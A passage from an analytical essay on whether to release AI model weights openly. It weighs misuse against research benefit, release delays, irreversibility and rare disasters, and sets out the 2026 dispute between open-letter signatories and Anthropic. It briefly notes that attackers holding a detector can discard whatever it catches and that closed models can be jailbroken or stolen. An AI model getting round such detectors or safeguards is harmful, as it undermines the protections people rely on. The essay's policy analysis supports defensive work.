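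Detectors need more care, because an attacker with a copy of one can discard whatever it catches before sending anything. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a test of Grover, a model built to imitate fake news. After its developers discarded the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A company could therefore publish the design of its activation probe but keep the trained version private, as long as trusted outsiders can still test it.

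### Delay, irreversibility and rare disasters

The formula assumes that the benefit and the harm start at the same time, but attackers can use a model on the day of release, while defenders have to invent a method, test it and persuade companies to adopt it. In the first example, with m set to zero, suppose the harm of 0.01 a year starts at once and the benefit of 0.015 a year starts after 12 months. The total benefit then doesn't match the total harm until the end of the third year. By then, other models might have supported the same research.

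Delaying a release can help if defenders use the time. Critics of OpenAI's delay with GPT-2 pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. That works for software because a patch is usually ready by then. No comparable patch makes an open model safe, so defenders have to use the delay to protect something other than the model itself.

In cybersecurity, defenders can repair the programs that attackers might target with a new model. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders with limited access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organizations register before using the companies' strongest models for security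 work. Two weeks is enough time to run tests, but probably not to repair thousands of programs.

Defenders may have less time to prepare than before. AISI found that the best open model it tested trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at three to twelve months, depending on the ability. If open models keep following this closely, withholding a model mostly gives defenders some months to prepare, which are more useful when they know what to fix.

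Because a release cannot be undone, a developer may do better to test the model first, even when immediate release has a positive expected gain. Suppose the developer thinks m is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.007 a year, with the other inputs as in the first example. The average is 0.004, which is below the threshold of 0.005, so immediate release has an expected gain of 0.001 in the first year. If three months of testing would reveal the true value, releasing only if m is low has an expected gain of 0.0015 over the same year, despite the delay. The gain is larger because the developer avoids releasing the model if m is 0.007. The advantage of waiting would be smaller if the tests were poor.

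Rare severe harms make averages misleading in another way. Suppose m is 0.001 for 99 releases in 100 and 2 for the remaining one, which doesn't increase ordinary misuse but causes an attack with twice the yearly harm of all closed models. The typical release is a net gain, but the average m is about 0.021, four times the threshold. Even 20 releases in a row without a disaster would give little reassurance, because that would happen about 82% of the time if each release had a 1% chance of causing one.

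Closed models also carry rare but severe risks. People might jailbreak or steal the most capable ones, and a defense that prevented one disaster would be worth far more than you would expect from its average effect. But the people most likely to attempt such an attack are probably the most willing to adapt to a defense, and current defenses do worst against them. Open research would reduce this risk most if it produced defenses that still work against attackers who adapt.

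### The dispute of 2026

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the July letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose performance approached that of the US frontier. The first version had 25 signatories. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatory companies by early August and read the letter as an attempt to prevent US restrictions imposed in the name of safety. He thought the worry was reasonable given what had happened to Claude Fable 5, which the US government had temporarily placed under export controls, according to Zingg and colleagues.

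The signatories claim that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they cite no study of how often open research has improved the safeguards on deployed models. The record on jailbreak defenses supports their claim that outsiders can develop safeguards, but gives less support to the idea that companies then use them.

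Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. Microsoft's copy of the letter also lists AMD, another chipmaker, and Amazon, which rents out computing power. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had argued that open models would help customers control their AI costs. Meta and Mistral publish open models, and Hugging Face hosts them. In the letter, the signatories also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and ask the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers.

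Google and OpenAI are harder to classify because both sell closed models but still signed. They also publish open models, and supporting open weights in general doesn't commit them to releasing their best systems.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on its website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the tests should determine whether open models are riskier.

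Amodei's biological example concerns m. It doesn't show that open weights fail to help researchers develop safeguards, and he offers no other evidence of this. His call for testing is still a reasonable response to uncertainty about m, particularly when a release can't be undone.

Anthropic has its own commercial interest. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, as it headed toward a possible trillion-dollar stock market listing. Amodei denies that he aims to protect Anthropic from competition. He points out that a ban on US businesses using open models would do nothing about malicious users. But he does support tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would slow some of Anthropic's competitors.

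Anthropic's September report on GLM-5.3 further supported his concern. Fasano and colleagues wrote that the model had no meaningful safeguards against misuse and noted that CAISI had also found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The evidence about its abilities therefore doesn't come from Anthropic alone, although the comparison with Claude's safeguards comes from Anthropic's own tests. The report makes a large m more plausible for models of this kind, but it doesn't address what researchers could learn from the weights.

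The Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. Their employers have competing interests in open release, which may help explain why the document sets research priorities without saying whether the benefits exceed the risks. Bengio and colleagues recognize the value of open weights for research and customization but warn that the risks spread irreversibly across borders. They want developers to test the worst that attackers could do by deliberately retraining models for harm before release. They also recommend filtering training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards.

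Researchers outside the companies are divided as well. Zingg and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, think openness currently favors attackers but don't recommend a single level of transparency for every use. Kapoor and colleagues were more favorable to open models in 2024. Most of them worked at universities or nonprofits, but some worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which later signed the letter. Brookings, a US think tank, argues that open and closed models complement each other.

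Nearly all these parties favor more testing, but they disagree about what should justify a restriction. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm carries little risk with a small model that adds little to what people can already download. It is riskier with a model that may greatly increase what attackers can do, because the developer could no longer withdraw the model by the time the harm appeared.
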